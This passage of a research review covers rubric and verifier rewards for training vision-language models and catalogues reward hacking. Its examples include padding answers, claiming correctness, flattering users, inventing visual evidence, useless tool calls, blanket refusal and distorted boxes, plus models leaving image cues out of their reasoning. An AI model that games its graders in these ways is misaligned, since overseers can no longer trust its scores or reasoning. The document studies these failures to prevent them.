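The four setups are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, and the one without a verifier is slightly ahead. A developer who measured only this accuracy would have no reason to hide the reference or use a verifier.

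In one example, a question about a power plant asked which component makes steam from coal and water. The response described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. The extractor found no answer to copy, so the verifier gave it zero, but a judge gave it full credit.

The verifier isn't a complete defense, though. On adversarial responses, checkable criteria had a false-positive rate of 21.4%, compared with 13.7% for judged ones. An extractor can apparently infer the correct value, or take it from the intermediate steps, even when the response doesn't give it as the answer.

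The evidence against showing the image is also fairly weak. With about three criteria per response, the increase from 11.5% to 14.1% is at most about 20 criteria. Yu and colleagues argue that even small leaks matter because training reinforces them repeatedly. That is plausible, but they didn't train a policy with each setup, so the audit doesn't show how much these restrictions contributed to the benchmark gains.

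### Who writes the criteria

Other methods get their criteria from different sources. Tian and colleagues have Gemini 3 Pro write them from the image, the question and a reference answer. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts them from the policy's own correct answers. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) splits each new caption into claims and checks them one by one.

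| Method | Source of the criteria | Grader's access to the image or video | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | None | Answer-only reward | 66.25 → 68.04 and 61.94 → 62.45 |
| Jia and colleagues | Policy's correct answers | None | Answer-only reward | 53.75 → 55.26 |
| Gao and colleagues | Claims in the new caption and a reference caption | Full | One score for the whole caption | 37.42 → 41.39 |

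The results in this table aren't comparable because the models and tests differ. Gao and colleagues also had no answer-only reward to use as a baseline, because a caption has no single correct answer.

### Criteria from a stronger model

Tian and colleagues wrote rubrics for about 50,000 questions, with an average of seven criteria each. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the rubric and the final answer each count for half of the main reward. Some criteria describe a pitfall, such as a common misreading, and a response that makes that mistake loses all credit for both its answer and the rest of its rubric.

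The method also assigns credit within a response. For each criterion, the judge quotes the sentence that shows whether the response meets it, and the resulting advantage applies only to the text up to the end of that sentence. For example, if the first sentence of a note gives January correctly and the second gets March wrong, the credit for January applies only to the first sentence, while the penalty for March applies to both. Together with scoring each criterion separately across the group, this raised the average from 67.74 to 68.04, so nearly all of the gain over the answer-only reward came from using a rubric at all.

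The headline gain of 1.79 points is an average over four scores, three of which come from MMMU and its harder version. Averaged over all 11 reported scores, the gain is about one point. The rubric run scored lower than the answer-only run on three of the 11, and it lost 2.8 points on the MathVerse questions that depend most on the figure.

The two runs also used different batch sizes. The answer-only run collected 480 prompts at a time and made five updates from them, while the rubric run collected 192 and made one. The answer-only run therefore made about twice as many updates per pass through the data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the rubric.

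### Criteria from the policy's own answers

Jia and colleagues build rubrics without a stronger VLM. They sample eight answers per question and keep the correct ones. If there are more than three, GPT-OSS-120B, a text-only model, lists the steps they share, since a step found in most correct solutions is probably necessary, while a step found in only one may be a mistake or a detour. A smaller text model then judges new answers, and the rubric reward is the share of listed steps an answer contains. Training also rewards a correct final answer.

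This procedure produced rubrics for 67% of the training questions. The policy rarely got most of the remaining questions right, so the method provides the least guidance on the hardest questions. The procedure also never checks the steps against the image. If the policy often reaches correct answers through the same misreading or shortcut, that error can become a criterion.

The largest gain was in consistency. Jia and colleagues define strict accuracy as the share of answers that are correct and agree with the model's reasoning, as judged by another model. The table shows averages over five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

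| Training | Accuracy | Strict accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 45.2 | 3.8 |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 47.1 | 6.7 |
| Answer and a judge without a rubric | 53.1 | 49.4 | 3.7 |
| Answer, judge and rubric | 55.3 | 53.2 | 2.0 |

With the answer-only reward, the model more often reasoned toward one answer and then gave another that happened to be correct. The rubric reversed this trend, and a comparison with a judge that had no rubric shows that the specific criteria mattered. Strict accuracy still doesn't measure how well the model reads images, because an answer based on a misread chart can be consistent with the model's reasoning. The judge also made each training step about 40% slower.

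### Claims from the response itself

The rubrics above list in advance what a good response should contain. This works less well for long descriptions, since nobody can list every false statement a model might make. Gao and colleagues instead split each video caption into short claims, and a VLM with access to the video judges whether each claim is true.

They also compare the true claims with those in a reference caption by Gemini 3 Pro. Let n be the number of claims in the new caption, m the number of true claims that match the reference, e the number of other true claims, and R the number of claims in the reference. Within one category of claims, such as actions or objects,

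precision = (m + 0.5e) / n

recall = (m + 0.5e′) / (R + 0.5e′)

where e′ is the smaller of e and R − m. The main reward is 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall. True details that the reference omits therefore earn some credit, but only half as much as matches.

Suppose the reference has 10 claims, and the policy pads its caption with 10 trivial but true details. For precision, the plain reward in the table gives every true claim full credit. For recall, it counts only claims that match the reference.

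| Caption | Claims | True | Matching the reference | Plain reward | Gao and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Padded | 20 | 18 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Padding raises the plain reward but lowers the adjusted one. A separate length penalty, which the table leaves out, discourages padding further.

DREAM-1K tests video descriptions using F1, which combines precision and recall. Training with a judge's score for the whole caption produced an F1 of 37.42, plain claim scores produced 38.78, and the adjusted version produced 41.39. Compared with the whole-caption score, the adjusted version raised precision from 36.5 to 48.2 but lowered recall from 38.4 to 36.3. The captions became more accurate but covered slightly fewer of the reference events, as one would expect from a reward that weights precision more than twice as heavily as recall.

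### Fixed and changing criteria

Shan and Shao's survey suggests that researchers have tried a wider range of rubrics for text models than for multimodal ones. Of the 11 text methods in its main table, three start from general principles and another three learn or revise their criteria during training. None of the four multimodal methods, three for images and one for audio, does either. With so few examples, the difference is probably due more to how new the multimodal work is than to any limit that images impose.

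Rubrics for images can use general criteria. *Genesis* (2026) scores every response on the same three criteria: whether each step is valid, whether the steps match a reference solution, and whether they form a coherent chain. This removes the need to write a rubric for each image. But the criteria contain no visual facts, so the judge has to get those from the reference solution.

The reason to revise rubrics is that a policy can overfit to one list. Shan and Shao treat a rubric as one sample from the many lists someone could reasonably write for a prompt, and describe reward hacking as learning that sample's quirks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics stay fixed while the policy changes. Revising a rubric for a text task requires rereading only the prompt and some responses. For an image task, a strong VLM would presumably have to inspect the image again, and any new misreading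 would affect the reward.

### Should the grader see the image?

The case for hiding the image from the grader depends on a good rubric. If the criteria already contain the relevant facts, the grader only has to compare two pieces of text, which takes less compute and prevents it from solving the problem on the policy's behalf. The strong VLM that writes the rubric reads each image once, whereas a grader with the image would have to read it again for every rollout and could misread it each time.

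Text-only grading has two weaknesses. First, the rubric may contain an error. If the rubric writer misreads March's bar as 75, the judge will penalize every correct reading. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes pass directly into the reward. Second, a response may make a claim that no criterion covers. If a note correctly reports the rise but adds that February was the worst month, a judge without the chart can't tell whether that claim is true.

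The audit by Yu and colleagues measured the risk of showing the image, but it couldn't detect this second kind of benefit, which is the main one, because it scored responses only on the criteria in their rubrics. For comparison, removing the image hurt Wang, Guan and colleagues' step scorer more than removing the list of facts did.

The better choice therefore depends on the task. For a question with a short answer and a few foreseeable visual facts, a text-only grader with a verifier seems safer. For a caption or a long description, the grader needs the image, because the rubric can't anticipate everything the response might claim. A long answer to a chart question falls in between. A text-only grader could score the rubric's criteria while a VLM checked only the visual claims those criteria don't cover, but none of these papers tests that combination.

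## Reward hacking in image tasks

Verifiers, reward models and rubrics all miss some faults, and a policy that trains against one of them for long enough may learn to produce those faults. Some of these shortcuts work equally well on text and images, while others work only because the grader can't or doesn't check what the image shows.

### Shortcuts known from text

The most familiar form of reward hacking is writing longer answers to get a higher reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this to the human comparisons used to train reward models. People find complex answers hard to judge and tend to rate longer ones higher, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher too. The policy then pads its answers with repetition and elaborate formatting.

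A rubric can also encourage padding. Shan and Shao describe a case in which about 90% of a rubric's weight was on criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a particular medical fact. After reinforcement learning, the grader with the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise, less accurate and worse overall.

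Stock phrases can earn credit too. In the same case, boilerplate advice to see a doctor was enough to satisfy criteria with 8.4% of the weight. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examines responses that simply claim to be correct, which a judge can score highly. The paper measures the effect by regrading responses with a prompt that gives no credit for such claims and requires the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion. In one of the paper's runs, after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight responses got full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so rubric scores could no longer be used to rank the responses within those groups.

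A policy can also flatter its grader or agree with a user's mistake, which researchers call sycophancy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats length, sycophancy and claims of correctness as biases of the judge:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias term. Nothing in this equation depends on the type of input, so all these shortcuts should also be available on image tasks.

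### Shortcuts that an image adds

The table lists the main shortcuts, with invented examples based on the shop's bar chart.

| Shortcut | Input | Example | Reward that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Text or image | Ten true but trivial remarks about the chart | Rubric that mainly credits inclusion |
| Empty format | Text or image | Correct tags around a guess | Format reward |
| Stock phrases | Text or image | "I have verified this figure" | Judge that accepts such claims |
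| Flattery | Text or image | Agreement with the owner's wrong figure | Grader that favors agreement |
| Invented visual evidence | Image | The right answer, with bar heights that aren't in the chart | Check of the final answer only |
| Decorative tool use | Image | A close-up of the chart's title, then a guess | Bonus for any tool call with a correct answer |
| Blanket refusal | Mainly image | A refusal to discuss any chart | Reward that favors refusing |
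| Distorted boxes | Image | A box around the whole chart | Loose check of location |

Text-only models can also refuse too readily. When a request includes an image, though, whether it is harmful may depend on what the image shows, and a model that always refuses can do so without using the image's content.

Some VLMs can call a tool that crops and enlarges part of the image. *FaithEyes* (2026) criticizes a common bonus that rewards a model for calling a tool and answering correctly, even if the crop was useless. Citing earlier work, it reports that only about half of correct answers involve a crop that contains the object in question. *CodeV* (2025) uses GPT-4o to check each crop and counts an answer as faithful if any crop contains the object. A useless crop doesn't prove that the model guessed, since it may have read the answer from the full image.

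*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tests more directly whether tool calls cause correct answers. It finds that tools raise average accuracy, but the gain comes from a minority of rollouts. Many others ignore the returned crop or call tools in an incoherent order. The paper hypothesizes that rewards for outcomes and tool calls produce this behavior.

Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey also describes models that shrink a bounding box to a single pixel or expand it to cover the whole image. Each trick works only against particular checks. A tiny box can pass a check that its center lies on the object, but its IoU is close to zero. The surplus boxes in VLM-R1 exploited a different flaw, in how the software handled absent objects.

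### A reward that favors refusal

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained VLMs with flawed rewards. Each prompt paired an image with a request, and the model was supposed to answer benign requests and refuse risky ones. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, first with SFT on 2,439 examples and then with GRPO on 649 requests.

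The main part of the first reward, R1 ("outcome-only"), depends on the type of request and on whether the response contains a typical refusal phrase.

| Request | Refusal | Any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

Smaller terms subtract 0.01 per word, penalize repetition and add 0.1 if the response has more than five words.

The name is misleading because R1 does not depend on whether an answer is correct. If someone asks how the shop's sales changed, the false reply "Sales fell sharply after January, unfortunately" scores 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.06 = 1.54, while an accurate 50-word explanation scores 1.10. The false reply would have scored zero under the final-answer rewards in earlier sections, so results with R1 are weak evidence about ordinary RLVR.

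R1 also favors refusal when the model is unsure. Suppose it thinks a request is risky with probability q and otherwise benign. Ignoring the smaller terms, the expected rewards are

refusing: 3q − 1.5(1 − q) = 4.5q − 1.5

answering: −3q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.5 − 4.5q

Refusing is better whenever q is above one-third. But on the 415 benign and 234 risky training requests, a model that refused everything would earn an average of only 0.12, while one that sorted them perfectly would earn 2.04. Blanket refusal is mostly a fallback for a model that can't tell benign requests from risky ones.

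The second reward, R2, halves the weight of a milder version of these scores and adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer:

word score = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

If the reference is "Sales rose by 30", the reply "Sales fell by 30" contains three of its four words and earns 2.6 of the 3 points. R2 rewards the model for addressing the question, but it doesn't reliably measure correctness either.

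### Two ways to count failures

Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger VLM, served as the standard for judging the trained models. It received the image, the request, its risk label, a reference response and the trained model's answer, then classified the answer as reward hacking or not. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of the trained model's answers classified as reward hacking.

The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share, counted only among answers that earned a higher training reward than the SFT model's answer to the same request.

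| Reward compared with the SFT model's answer | Hacking | Not hacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Same or lower | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| All | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The RHR is 30/100 = 30%, and the NRFR is 20/40 = 50%. Half of the answers that the reward scored as improvements were failures, so the reward is a poor measure of quality.

Yao, Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures whenever the NRFR was above the RHR. That doesn't follow, because the NRFR can include requests on which the SFT model had already failed. In the example, the SFT model might already have failed on 15 of the 20 requests. Since each word lowers the reward by 0.01, replacing a needless refusal with a slightly shorter one can count as a newly rewarded failure.

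The SFT model's hacking rate would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report it. The NRFR was higher than the RHR at 2 and 32 billion parameters with both R1 and R2. The paper's chart includes only settings where this happened, so it doesn't show how often the opposite occurred.

Better evidence of harm comes from a separate test, in which the judge scored the SFT and trained models' answers from 0 to 10. With R1, the 2-billion-parameter model's training reward rose while its score fell to 0.98 points below the SFT model's. However, the judge's prompt identified which model produced each answer, which could have influenced the scores.

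*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar comparison to detect hacking in rubric-based training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a fixed bias in either judge, such as always scoring 0.1 too high, would keep the gap between their scores constant. A widening gap therefore suggests that the policy is learning to produce what the training judge overrates.

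### Hacking rates by reward and model size

The table shows the RHR on 320 clearly benign or risky requests, in percent. R3 adds a keyword check of visual evidence to R2.

| Parameters | R1 | R2 | R3, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Matching the reference's words lowered the hacking rate at every model size, most clearly in the two smaller models. Larger models also hacked less, possibly because they were better at telling benign requests from risky ones and so had less reason to refuse. With R1, however, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters removed only about three failures.

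The hacking rate leaves out many of the answers that training made worse. At 32 billion parameters, R1 made 54.9% of answers worse than the SFT model's, but the judge labeled only 18.3% of all answers as hacking, so at least two-thirds of the worse answers must have had some other fault. They may have been short and vague, since R1 rewards brevity and ignores content. With R2, 26.4% of answers were worse, although the average score rose by 0.22 points.

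Adding ambiguous requests to training and testing raised the smallest model's reward hacking rate (RHR) from 42.6% to 48.1% with R1. Yao, Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to R1, which favors refusing these requests even though the reference responses answer them with a safety note. But the rate rose almost as much, from 25.5% to 30.6%, with R2, which favors answering them, so the difficulty of the requests probably matters too.

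### Checking visual evidence

For R3, a large VLM listed the objects, people and actions in each training image, about 19 items on average. The reward added points for mentioning these items and subtracted points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference. A model could therefore gain points by naming a few objects without using them in its answer, and lose points for describing something accurately in different words.

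R3 had a higher hacking rate than R2 at all four sizes. Each difference is only about 7 to 11 answers, but the consistent direction suggests that the keyword check did some harm.

The cause is less clear. Yao, Wang and colleagues think the models stuffed their answers with keywords. But the judge counts needless refusals and generic, irrelevant or overcautious answers as hacking, and none of its criteria explicitly covers an otherwise helpful answer that invents a visual detail. The hacking rate is therefore a poor measure of the shortcut that R3 supposedly encouraged.

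The team also tried replacing the keyword check with a VLM judge that assessed whether the image supported the response's claims. This lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable and otherwise hurts.

This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect. The keyword check was tested on safety requests and the VLM judge on questions about charts, where the starting rate was much lower. Also, Qwen3-VL-235B was both the judge in training and the standard in the final evaluation. The chart model could have learned to satisfy this judge, and the evaluation would have counted that as an improvement. The paper doesn't give the number of chart questions, so it's hard to tell how much of the result is due to chance.

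*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) isolates the effect of the verifier in a text task where models must infer a logical rule from examples. One verifier checks only whether the proposed rule gives the right results on those examples, so a model can pass by listing the result for each one. The other also requires the rule to work on a logically equivalent version of the task, where such a list fails. Training with the first verifier produced such shortcuts, and training with the second eliminated them. Running both R3 verifiers on the same chart questions, with a different model as the final judge, would be an equally direct test for images.

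### One phrase worth five points

Yao, Wang and colleagues also compared three training algorithms using an extreme reward. Whatever the image showed, the reward was 5 for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. Long responses received a further penalty.

The algorithms were GRPO, its variant DAPO, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Suppose one of eight rollouts gives the special sentence and earns 5, while the other seven earn −1. The advantage of that rollout is 5 − (−1) = 6 in RLOO and 2.65 in GRPO. If the sentence earned 50 instead, the advantage would be 51 in RLOO and still 2.65 in GRPO.

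Across the model sizes tested, the hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why models trained with it adopted the sentence more slowly than those trained with RLOO. This division can't explain the high rate for the smallest DAPO model, because DAPO also divides by the standard deviation.

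The team recommends GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But the special sentence scored highest under this reward, so the test partly measures how fast each algorithm learns. An algorithm that learns slowly from a flawed reward may learn just as slowly from a good one.

### Proposed causes and remedies

The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues offers a general explanation of reward hacking, the proxy compression hypothesis. People want answers to be accurate, relevant, safe and well reasoned, but a reward compresses these qualities into one number. Very different answers can then receive the same score. For example, chart rollouts A and D scored the same because both answered 30, although D misread both bars. Training pushes the policy toward whichever high-scoring behavior is easiest to produce. If the grader is also updated during training, it and the policy may develop the same blind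 spots.

For image tasks, the survey names three specific causes: rewards that check only the final answer, models that use language more easily than images, and graders with exploitable rules. The first two fit the blind-training results, in which models improved without seeing the figures. The general hypothesis is harder to test because almost any case of reward hacking can be described afterward as a loss of information in the reward.

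To address these causes, developers can score intermediate steps, make the model describe the image before reasoning, or add constraints such as a penalty on box size. They can also tighten a check as the model improves, for example by raising the IoU a box needs to earn any reward. Remedies from text include limiting how far the policy drifts from its starting point, capping high rewards, and updating the grader on the policy's latest answers. The survey warns that updating the grader without outside evidence, such as new human preferences, can reinforce the shared blind spots. It collects these methods from many papers but doesn't test them against one another, so it offers little help in choosing between them.

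### Matched tests with text and images

The survey also argues that adding images makes the compression worse, which implies that hacking should be more severe on image tasks. The experiments by Yao, Wang and colleagues can't test this because they include no text-only version. They show that VLMs exploit flawed rewards, but a text model trained with R1 might have done so just as often.

The closest matched comparison between images and text concerns sycophancy in already trained models. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, asked VLMs yes-or-no questions about either an image or a written description of it, then added a user's opinion. GPT-4o changed 12.36% of its answers with images and 7.5% with descriptions. InternVL2-8B, an open model, changed 19.44% and 13.54%. Models changed their answers more often when the images had lower resolution, which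 suggests that they defer to the user when they are unsure of what they see.

However, the two versions weren't equally difficult, because the descriptions stated the answer outright. For example, one mentioned a boy in a blue shirt when the question was whether his shirt was blue. The gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding the answer as well as the type of input. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning, so it shows a weakness that a reward could amplify, but not that rewards amplify it in practice.

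Shortcuts that depend on images may also be harder to notice. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) gave models misleading cues in text or in images. The models rarely mentioned subtle image cues in their reasoning, but mentioned explicit text cues more often. A developer who looks for reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning could therefore miss more of it on image tasks.

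None of these studies trains the same model with the same flawed reward on matched text and image questions. Such an experiment would need an independent grader and should compare the two runs at equal reward as well as after the same number of steps. If the model learned more slowly from images, it might seem to hack less only because it had not yet found the shortcut.
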